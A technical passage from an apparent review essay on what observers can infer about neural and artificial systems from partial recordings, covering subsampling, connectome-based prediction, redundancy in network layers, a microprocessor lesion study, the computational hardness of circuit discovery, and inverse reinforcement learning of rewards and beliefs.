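Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, use a similar approach to recover a whole distribution. They study neuronal avalanches, which are cascades of spikes separated by pauses. If an observer has a probability $p$ of seeing each spike, an avalanche of 5,000 spikes looks like one of about 50 when $p$ is 1%. For systems near the critical point, the true distribution $P$ and the observed one $P_{\text{sub}}$ are related approximately by

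$$P(s) \approx p\,P_{\text{sub}}(p s),$$

where $s$ is the size of the avalanche. This suggests a test that needs no access to the full system. The observer discards more and more of her recorded neurons and rescales the distribution each time. If the rescaled curves coincide, the system is probably near the critical point, and she can extrapolate to its full size.

Levina and Priesemann applied the test to neurons growing in a dish, recording about 60 out of tens of thousands. The curves did not coincide in young cultures, but they did once the cultures matured, after about three weeks. This doesn't contradict the value of 0.984 in living animals, since a culture in a dish may well settle into a different state from a brain that receives constant sensory input.

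Both methods assume something close to a random sample. Recording only the units within a microscope's window can produce false structure in the data. Levina and colleagues simulated a model of sandpile avalanches in which a small window produced peaks in the distribution of avalanche sizes, at multiples of the number of units in the window, that were absent from the full system.

*Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* recently extended the approach to a circuit's connections. It treats the recorded neurons as samples from a larger circuit and infers the distribution of connection strengths, rather than the strength of each connection. An observer could use this distribution to build circuits with the right overall behaviour, but not to determine what a particular unrecorded neuron was doing.

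### A map of the connections

Knowing how neurons are connected helps to predict the activity of particular neurons. A connectome is a wiring diagram of the synapses in a brain or brain region. It leaves out much of the physiology, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input and how much input it needs before it fires.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many recorded neurons would make up for those gaps. Like Qian and colleagues, they fitted a student network to some of the neurons in a simulated teacher network. Their student had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, so they adjusted the student's neurons until their activity matched the recordings. They then compared the unrecorded neurons in the two networks. Two of the teachers had the wiring of real fruit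 fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that keeps track of the adult fly's heading.

With the connectome, a small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, but the prediction failed without it. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the dynamics, not on the size of the network.

A simplified circuit shows why dimensionality sets the number. Suppose that two shared variables, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, drive every neuron, and that the wiring diagram gives the weights:

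$$u_1 = \kappa_1, \qquad u_2 = \kappa_1 + \kappa_2, \qquad u_3 = 2\kappa_1 - \kappa_2,$$

where $u_i$ is the input to neuron $i$. The observer records neurons 1 and 2 and works out that their inputs are 3 and 5. Then $\kappa_1$ is 3, $\kappa_2$ is 2, and the input to the unrecorded neuron 3 must be 4. Another million neurons driven by the same two variables would need no more recording, because she could calculate their inputs in the same way. If she doesn't know the weights, she may still find the two variables, but they tell her nothing about neuron 3.

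The example also shows why it matters which neurons she records. If the input to neuron 2 were $2\kappa_1$, recording neuron 2 would add nothing to what she knew from neuron 1. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons would improve the predictions most, so experimenters can record those first.

By contrast, the observer in Dinc and colleagues' study knew only the recorded neurons' weights and needed to record about 10% of the million-neuron circuit to reconstruct it reliably.

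The result is still a best case, because the student followed the same kind of equations as the teacher. Real neurons may not, and a map of synapses may not show slow chemical signals like those that seem to prolong activity in the mouse aggression circuit. Predictions well above chance can also miss much of the activity. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* gives some idea of how much wiring alone explains in real data. A simple linear model that used the full connectome explained 56% of the similarity in activity between neurons. Compressing the connectome into a suitable geometric space first raised this to 68%.

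Complete maps are also rare outside small animals. For mammals, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes a dataset that combines connections, positions and activity for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in mouse visual cortex, which are a small part of one mouse's cortex.

A trained artificial network's developers know its complete wiring diagram, including every weight. They also know how each unit responds to its input, which the fly's connectome doesn't show. Given the network's input, they can calculate the activity of every unit without recording any of them, unless the network includes random steps.

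### Dynamics without an objective

These methods give the observer a better account of dynamics, meaning how activity changes over time. She can use delay embedding to recover the shape of the trajectory, multistep regression to estimate how long activity lasts, and a connectome to predict the activity of neurons she never recorded. The connectome also gives her much of the mechanism, but only because someone had already mapped the wiring.

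An objective doesn't follow from any of these. If Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's method worked perfectly on a real fly's heading circuit, the observer would know which way the fly was facing at every moment and how the circuit kept track of it. But a fly facing north might be trying to reach something in the north or get away from something in the south, and the heading circuit could behave identically in both cases.

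An assumption about what a circuit is for can fill gaps in the data. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion to fill in the unknown properties of its neurons. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 earlier studies. But the researchers had to supply the objective themselves, which is the reverse of inferring it from a recording.

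The agreement is some evidence for the assumption that the circuit's activity is organised to detect motion. But if a model with the same wiring predicted the recordings equally well after training on a different visual task, the wiring would explain the agreement, which would then be little evidence about motion.

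## An image classifier and a microprocessor: tests with known answers

Inferences about a brain are hard to check because nobody knows the correct answer. Some researchers have therefore tried similar methods on artificial systems, where they can record everything. For a microprocessor, they also already know how it works.

### Predicting a classifier's output from some of its units

Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits. The smaller network had four hidden layers (the layers between the image and the output) with 128 units each, and the larger had seven with 128 to 512 units each. Both had ten output units, one per digit, and labelled 97 to 98% of new images correctly.

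Arani and colleagues then simulated an experimenter who can record only some of the units at once. They usually chose ten random subsets of one hidden layer. For each subset, they ran images through the network and recorded the chosen units together with all ten output units. They pooled the recordings, filled each gap with the missing unit's average activity, and trained a second network to predict the output from the hidden units. They kept the total amount of data fixed, so recording more units at once meant using fewer images.

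Recording about 20% of a layer at a time gave predictions nearly as good as recording the whole layer. Wider layers needed a smaller share.

That 20% is the share of units recorded at any one time. Ten random subsets of that size together cover about 89% of the layer ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$), so most units contributed to the fitted model. A single small subset gave poor predictions. Adding subsets generally improved the predictions, even with the total amount of data held fixed, and the improvement was largest for the smallest subsets.

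Many small recordings can replace a large one only to the extent that the units contribute separately to the output. Suppose the output is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where the two units vary independently around zero. One recording contains $x_1$ and $y$, and another $x_2$ and $y$. The first shows that $y$ rises by 1 on average when $x_1$ does, and the second shows the same for $x_2$, which is enough to recover the formula. Now suppose $y = x_1 x_2$ and each unit is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Then $y$ is unrelated to either unit alone, and no number of such recordings will reveal the formula.

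Digit recognition is an easy case. Arani and colleagues point out that people learn a few standard ways to write each digit, so the images vary less than most things in the world. Their networks also had no feedback connections. When they applied the same analysis to 172 neurons from a monkey's premotor cortex, predictions of its hand velocity kept improving as they included more neurons, without levelling off. They attribute this to having recorded so little of the brain. Noise in their 50-millisecond spike counts could also contribute, since larger samples average it out.

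### Redundancy across random subsets

A stricter test shows the observer only one random subset of the units. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 30 image networks. One was ResNet50, trained to classify photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. They kept a random subset of the 2,048 units in the layer just before its output and trained a linear probe on that subset to classify images from other collections. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, a probe on 20% of the units had an accuracy within 5% of that of a probe on the whole layer.

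The table gives the percentage of randomly chosen units that a probe needed to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. This percentage varied a lot with the task.

| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

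Information in these layers is therefore spread widely enough for a random sample of units to capture much of it. A subset containing more than about 20% of the units in the ResNet50 layer did about as well as the same number of top principal components, even though computing those components requires recording every unit. It also did better than the same number of random weighted sums of all the units, so sampling actual units worked better here than the random-projection theory from the monkey study would suggest.

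The layer's width seems to allow the redundancy. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with only eight units in that layer, a probe needed about 90% of them. Training methods meant to discourage units from depending on each other made almost no difference.

Later work on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, supports the same conclusion. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that randomly removing up to half of an embedding's dimensions only slightly worsened search and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) kept only the first few dimensions instead of a random selection. Two models classified text almost as well with eight dimensions, or 0.2% of the total, but a third model lost about 13 points when cut to 12.5% of its dimensions.

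Redundancy has limits, though. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) describes models that match images with text. Removing randomly chosen directions from their embeddings usually reduced accuracy, severely in one model. Removing an equal number of directions that the researchers had identified as noise had no effect.

An average score can also hide what a sample has missed. Nanda and colleagues found that as they dropped units, accuracy fell for a few classes rather than evenly across all of them. This may be because only a few units carry the information about those classes, so a random sample can miss them all, as it can with a sparse code in motor cortex. Missing a variable that matters in one case out of a hundred would lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point. An objective that affects behaviour only in rare situations could be missed in the same way.

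### Predicting an output without knowing the objective

Arani and colleagues define understanding a system as being able to predict its output with small error. By that definition, an observer can understand a classifier without knowing its mechanism. Their second network, which had 48 hidden units, imitated parts of networks that had 512 and 1,536.

The definition also leaves out the objective, which for a classifier is a tendency learned in training. An observer who tests the network only on images like those in training could predict its output without learning which of two tendencies it has. The same problem arose with the maze agent that had only seen red doors.

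She could also predict the network's mistakes as accurately as its correct answers, because she is predicting only what it will output. To recognise a mistake, she has to know from some other source what the network is for.

The probes that Nanda and colleagues trained are even weaker evidence of an objective. They read CIFAR10's categories from ResNet50, which was never trained to sort images into those categories.

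### Every transistor in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, took a chip that engineers understand at every level and analysed it as if it were a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari Video Game System. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon, and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Engineers also know exactly how a transistor responds to its input, so the map was enough to simulate the chip. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor, so the observed fraction was one.

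The researchers knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. The researchers tested whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead towards this account.

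Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by damaging it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The damage had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

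None of the 186 transistors is specialised for a particular game such as Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that they were. Each one helps to carry out some simple operation, such as addition, and may seem specific to one game only because the other two don't use that operation while starting up. A fourth game might well need the same transistor. The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect may still be needed after the first frame, where the test stopped.

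Tuning curves were misleading in a different way. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate depends on some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting it. They suspect the curves reflect differences between stages of the game. If one stage has brighter colours and also runs different code, any transistor that switches often while that code runs will appear to respond to brightness.

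For dimensionality reduction, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which resembles PCA but doesn't allow negative values. They described the chip's activity during Space Invaders with six components, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these components with 25 signals of known purpose in the chip. One component followed the clock that keeps the chip's operations in step, another followed the same clock half a cycle later, and a third followed whether the processor was reading from memory or writing to it.

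These matches were correct, and Jonas and Kording learned something from them about the processor's current state. But the clock and the read-write signal don't explain what the chip is computing. Every program uses both, so identifying them reveals very little about how the chip adds two numbers or draws an alien. When a component matches a variable in a brain recording, researchers usually take it as a sign that the variable is important to the brain.

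Other methods also gave mixed results. The average activity of different regions had rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. The spectrum of this activity roughly followed a power law, which neuroscientists often interpret as a sign that a brain is at the critical point. Jonas and Kording also tested whether the past activity of one region helped to predict another's. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (the register where results collect), but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

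None of these analyses identified the game's objective. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, which the processor reads from memory one instruction at a time, and the same transistors run all three games. The recording contained enough data to reconstruct the part of the program that ran, but an observer would have needed to know the instruction code to read the instructions from it.

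### Is the processor a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Jonas and Kording themselves list several of the many differences between brains and chips. Brains are noisy, they have redundant parts, they evolved rather than being designed by engineers, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They accept that we should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other.

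Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip *easier* to analyse. It has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can change anything in it. The brain also has modules that can change how they respond and rhythms that may work like clocks. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful when applied to the brain. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador partly agreed, saying it isn't clear current methods could ever explain how the brain computes.

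The reply is stronger for some methods than for others. Dimensionality reduction relies on units that vary together, which redundancy makes more likely. A single wire in a processor can carry a bit that appears nowhere else, whereas the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied spread their information over hundreds of units. The poor results on the chip may therefore exaggerate how badly dimensionality reduction performs on brains. The problem with tuning curves doesn't depend on redundancy, because in any system a unit can correlate with a variable when both depend on something else.

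The experiment was also narrow. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, and it covered little more than their start-up. Jonas and Kording say that damaging transistors would have been much more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, for example by making it repeat one calculation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have searched for one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that standard methods applied without a hypothesis can fail even with complete data, but it doesn't show that better experiments would fail too.

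*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes trained networks as a test bed instead. They are probably more like brains than a processor is, but nobody designed their weights, so researchers can't look up the right explanation and check a method against it. However, testing only on systems that people already understand could favour methods that find the kind of simple mechanism we expect, while real networks may work in ways that nobody has thought of.

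### Which questions are too hard to compute

An observer who knows what she is looking for may still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this problem in multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that are also components of language models. Current tools can read language models only in part.

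They define a circuit as a subset of the network's units together with the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other units are removed. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the interesting question is whether a small sufficient circuit exists. A network of 100 units has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

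Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false, even an algorithm that doesn't check every possibility can't solve every case in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the network.

One of their proofs turns a problem known to be hard into a network. Suppose we have a list of who knows whom in a large crowd and want to know whether it includes four people who all know each other. We build a network with one input unit, one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and one output unit. We set the weights so that a pair's unit switches on only if the units for both people are on, and the output switches on only if at least six pair units are on. Then we ask whether 12 units are enough to switch the output on. The input, the output and six pairs take up eight units,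 which leaves four for people. Four people can form six acquainted pairs only if they all know each other. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find such groups of any size quickly, and computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no method can do that.

The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size.

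Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions and found that keeping networks shallow doesn't generally help. The table below lists some of their results, which apply to a given input or set of inputs unless otherwise noted.

| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | Intractable |
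| Is there one that works for every possible input? | Harder still |
| Can removing a few units change the output? | Intractable |
| Can copying a few units' activity from another run make the output match that run's? | Intractable |
| Does the output survive the loss of any few units from a chosen group? | Intractable, but feasible if the group is small |
| Which units respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Tractable |
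| What is one sufficient circuit, of any size, with at least one unit that it can't lose? | Tractable |

Finding units that respond selectively to a concept is one of the easy tasks. Jonas and Kording did something similar when they found transistors that seemed tuned to brightness, so we can answer a question easily and still learn little about the mechanism.

The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. An observer can find one by removing units in any fixed order. The output is right at the start, so if it is wrong once every unit is gone, the removal of some single unit must have changed it from right to wrong. The units present just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the circuit needs that unit. The observer can find the unit by repeatedly halving the range of units to search, which takes about ten runs for a network of 1,000 units.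 The circuit may still contain hundreds of units that it doesn't need.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why practical methods partly work. An automated method by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference. It is fast, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits reliably, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. The gap between one input and all inputs also helps explain why a circuit can match a network on the tested examples and fail on others.

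### Why typical networks may be easier

These worst-case results mean that no efficient method would work for certain networks, such as one whose weights encode a hard puzzle about acquaintances. They don't show that ordinary training produces such networks. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. For example, they may be redundant, and a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if there are many of them, though redundancy wouldn't make the smallest one easy to identify.

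Some of the hard questions may also be manageable in practice. An observer can translate the question about a small circuit for one input into a standard logic problem called satisfiability. That problem is intractable in the worst case too, but solvers often work well on real examples. The observer can't use the same translation for a circuit that has to work on every input.

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that real networks are so convenient, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which a standard method found a markedly different circuit after researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour. The search could be failing, or the network could contain several circuits that can each produce the behaviour, in which case a small change in the prompts may change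 which one the method finds. A faster computer would not make the answer unique if there are several such circuits.

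## A foraging agent: inferring rewards and beliefs

In the earlier cases, what researchers knew about a system's objective came from the people who designed the task or the machine. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the objective from an agent's behaviour, as a reward function that scores each step the agent takes. However, many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

### Two rewards for one mouse

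Suppose a mouse moves between a nest, a path and a food box. From the nest, it can stay or step onto the path. From the path, it can turn back or go on to the food, and from the food it always returns to the nest. The reward $R$ is 10 for reaching the food and 0 for any other step. The mouse discounts the future by $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, so a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now.

Now assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$, and change the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

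$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this potential shaping and credits it to Ng and colleagues. With $\Phi = 10$ for the path and 0 for the nest and the food, the two rewards are:

| Step | $R$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest to nest (stay) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
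| Nest to path | 0 | +9 | 9 |
| Path to nest | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Path to food | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Food to nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under $R'$ the mouse likes setting out, dislikes turning back and gets nothing for reaching the food. Yet it behaves exactly as it does under $R$. A trip to the food is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ under $R$ and 9 under $R'$. Setting out and turning back is worth 0 under $R$ and $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ under $R'$.

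This works for any choice of $\Phi$, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every plan that starts in $s_0$ gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan doesn't change. That amount doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so rebuilding the maze won't distinguish $R$ from $R'$ either.

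When outcomes are random, the reward can also change in other ways without changing its expected value. If a box contains food half the time, a reward of 10 for finding food has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for opening the box. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this kind of change S'-redistribution.

These rewards predict the same behaviour, but they may stop doing so if the discount changes. If $\Phi$ is 100 for the path, $R'$ gives 90 for setting out, −100 for turning back and −90 for reaching the food. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the mouse still goes to the food. At $\gamma = 0.5$, setting out and turning back gives $90 - 50 = 40$ every two steps, and going on to the food gives $90 - 45 = 45$ every three. Repeated forever, the shorter trip is worth more (about 53 against 51), so a mouse with reward $R'$ never eats, while a mouse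 with reward $R$ still does. An observer who assumes the wrong discount can therefore infer a reward that leads to different behaviour under the right one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this, and a similar result for an observer who is wrong about how the environment works.

### A mouse that plans badly

So far we have assumed that the mouse plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy (a choice of action in every state). The observer knows the agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because the planner might ignore the reward and always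 produce $\pi$.

All of these accounts fit the mouse:

- It wants food and plans well.
- It wants to avoid food and plans as badly as possible, always choosing what is worst for it.
- It wants nothing and has a fixed habit of walking to the food box.
- It gets a reward for whatever step it in fact takes, and always takes the step with the highest immediate reward.

Watching the agent in more mazes doesn't help, because a food-hater that always does the worst thing by its own standards looks like a food-lover in every maze.

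The obvious reply is that the accounts after the first are absurd, and that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any pair that fits also determines the policy, since a short program can run the planner on the reward. And a short program can turn the policy into the habit account. So

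$$K(\text{habit account}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of those two short programs. No account is much simpler than the habit. The food-hater is just as hard to exclude, because it takes only two minus signs to turn $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does to any reward what $p$ does to its negative.

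Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account we would accept for a human being is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe our biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account must include the size of that effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. All of these results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. But the problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to avoid.

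People often agree when they judge what someone else prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how well they plan, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone.

### More environments, or better assumptions

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. Some ambiguity remains whichever environments she chooses. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states always lead to the same choices, because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. Amin and Singh treat this as a choice of units, which seems right. They set aside the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. They prove that the observer can remove the rest of the ambiguity with only a logarithmic number of environments.

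A simple case shows how so few choices can be enough. Suppose the agent values the worst of three outcomes at 0, the best at 1, and the middle one at an unknown $v$. The observer offers the agent either the middle outcome for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and otherwise the worst. If the agent takes the certain outcome, $v$ is at least $p$; if it gambles, $v$ is at most $p$. By starting at $p = 0.5$ and halving the remaining range each time, the observer can find $v$ to within a thousandth in ten choices.

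Adding environments doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh exclude $R'$ before any experiment begins, by assuming that the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. $R'$ violates this assumption because it penalises the mouse by 10 for reaching the nest from the path but not for reaching it from the food. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent behaves optimally, which excludes the food-hater. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about optimality, and say that the ambiguity they describe is worse because experiments needn't resolve it.

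A milder assumption is that the agent is *nearly* rational. It usually picks the best action and makes random mistakes:

$$P(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/T},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the total reward it can expect after action $a$, and a larger $T$ means more mistakes. This suits an agent whose mistakes are random. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the observer will take the mistake for a preference.

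Inverse rational control (IRC) instead assumes that consistent mistakes come from false beliefs. Xaq Pitkow, one of its inventors, defines rational behaviour as "optimal but for the wrong model" in an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. An animal that keeps opening an empty box may be making a sensible decision given what it believes about how quickly food returns, so the observer must infer its beliefs as well as what it wants.

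### Two boxes and a coloured light

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) applies IRC to simulated agents that forage for food. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the task and the method step by step.

Food appears in and disappears from each of two boxes at random. The agent can't see inside, but each box shows one of five colours, and food is more likely when the colour is redder. The same colour can appear with or without food, so the agent can't rely on colour alone.

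The agent can walk between the boxes, stop to groom at a place halfway, or press a button to open the box in front of it. Food is worth 1, each move costs 0.2, a press costs 0.3, and grooming earns 0.2. The agent knows how the task works in general but has some of the numbers wrong:

| Chance per step | True value | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
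| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

It also misjudges the two settings that control the colours, taking them to be 0.42 and 0.66 when they are 0.40 and 0.60.

This is a partially observed Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent sees only hints about the state of the world. The agent's belief, the probability it assigns to each box containing food, sums up everything useful in those hints. The agent can therefore plan as if its beliefs were the states.

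Each setting of the numbers, including the costs, defines a different problem with its own best policy. IRC searches for the setting that makes the agent's recorded actions most probable. Because the beliefs are hidden, Wu and colleagues start with a guess at the numbers and work out which beliefs the agent probably held at each moment. They then adjust the numbers to make those beliefs and the recorded actions more probable, and repeat both steps until the fit stops improving. The final setting may fit better than similar ones without being the best overall. The method also requires the observer to know what the agent saw.

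Wu and colleagues report that they recovered the simulated agents' assumptions and rewards. The test was favourable because the simulated agents belonged to the family they were searching. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the method to tasks with continuous movement.

### Optimism or a cheap button

False beliefs and unusual costs can look the same from outside. Consider a simpler agent that ignores the colours and presses as soon as the chance of food exceeds the cost of pressing. (The example is a simplification of the two-box task, and Wu and colleagues' agents plan further ahead.) Just after it opens a box, it knows the box is empty. If food appears with probability $g$ and disappears with probability $d$, its belief $b$ then changes at each step according to

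$$b_{t+1} = (1-d)\,b_t + g\,(1-b_t).$$

For box 1, this gives:

| Steps since opening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief with the true numbers | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Belief with the agent's numbers | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

An optimist with the false numbers and a pressing cost of 0.30 presses after two steps, as does an accurate agent with a pressing cost of 0.25. At box 2, both press after three steps. An observer could not tell the two agents apart from their presses, however long the recording.

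A stiffer button distinguishes the two agents. If it adds 0.40 to the cost, the optimist needs a belief above 0.70, which it never reaches, so it stops pressing. The accurate agent needs 0.65 and presses after ten steps. In the full task, the colours and the walking costs provide more evidence of this kind, but it may not be enough to tell the agents apart.

Beliefs are easier to recover if the observer already knows the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's choices reveal its model of the environment if it can pursue many different goals and the observer can set them. If the agent can carry out sequences of up to 101 sub-goals with at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, their bound lets an observer recover a transition probability of 0.15 to within about 0.05. They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning,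 which uses a known world model to find an unknown goal. In IRC, the observer knows neither the goal nor the world model at the start, and can infer them only after narrowing down the possibilities for both.

### Looking for the belief inside a network

The fitted model gives a belief for every moment, which the observer can then look for inside the agent. Pitkow said in a talk that the team had trained an artificial neural network on a more general version of the foraging task, inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour, and found the properties of its activity that implemented those beliefs.

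Wu, Kwon and colleagues divide the search into encoding (how activity represents the belief), recoding (how the represented belief changes over time) and decoding (how it leads to an action). They report recovering the dynamics of the beliefs from the simulated activity. Pitkow explains in Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* that if the modelled thoughts and their representation in the brain change in parallel, researchers can be more confident that the model has captured the computation.

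Recoding is a stricter test than an ordinary linear probe. In the table above, the gap between the belief and its eventual value shrinks by 20% per step with the true numbers and by 30% with the agent's. Rescaling a signal can't turn one curve into the other, so a signal in the network that follows the 30% curve is evidence that the network has the false belief the observer attributed to it. The evidence is weaker if the probe can combine many units that change at different speeds, because it might construct either curve.

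To test whether the network uses the signal, the observer could raise it just after the network opens a box and see whether the network presses sooner. Pitkow points out that a brain might represent a probability directly, as its logarithm, or as a series of samples, so the observer may also have to look for the belief in several forms.

Internal measurements also help rule out some of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts. If changing a signal that stands for the food's location sends the mouse to a different place, the mouse isn't just following a fixed habit. Researchers have found such signals inside maze-solving networks. But internal measurements can't rule out the account in which the mouse hates food. Suppose that a signal is high for food and the mouse always takes the action with the highest signal. The observer can call the signal a benefit that the mouse seeks or a harm that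 it perversely chooses, and no recording can show which is right. Most people would pick the first without thinking, which is the kind of shared assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

### Twenty objectives for a fly

Neural activity can also help to choose between objectives that behaviour alone can't distinguish. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 possible objectives for fruit flies exploring without a task. Brezovec and colleagues had earlier recorded brain activity in flies walking on a ball in the dark with their heads held still. Activity in one small region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

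Kutscher and colleagues trained a separate simulated fly on each objective, with the same body, network design and amount of training. Some objectives rewarded curiosity, such as seeking out whatever the fly predicted badly. Others rewarded variety of experience or control over what happens next. The researchers then put each simulated fly on a virtual ball and compared it with nine real flies.

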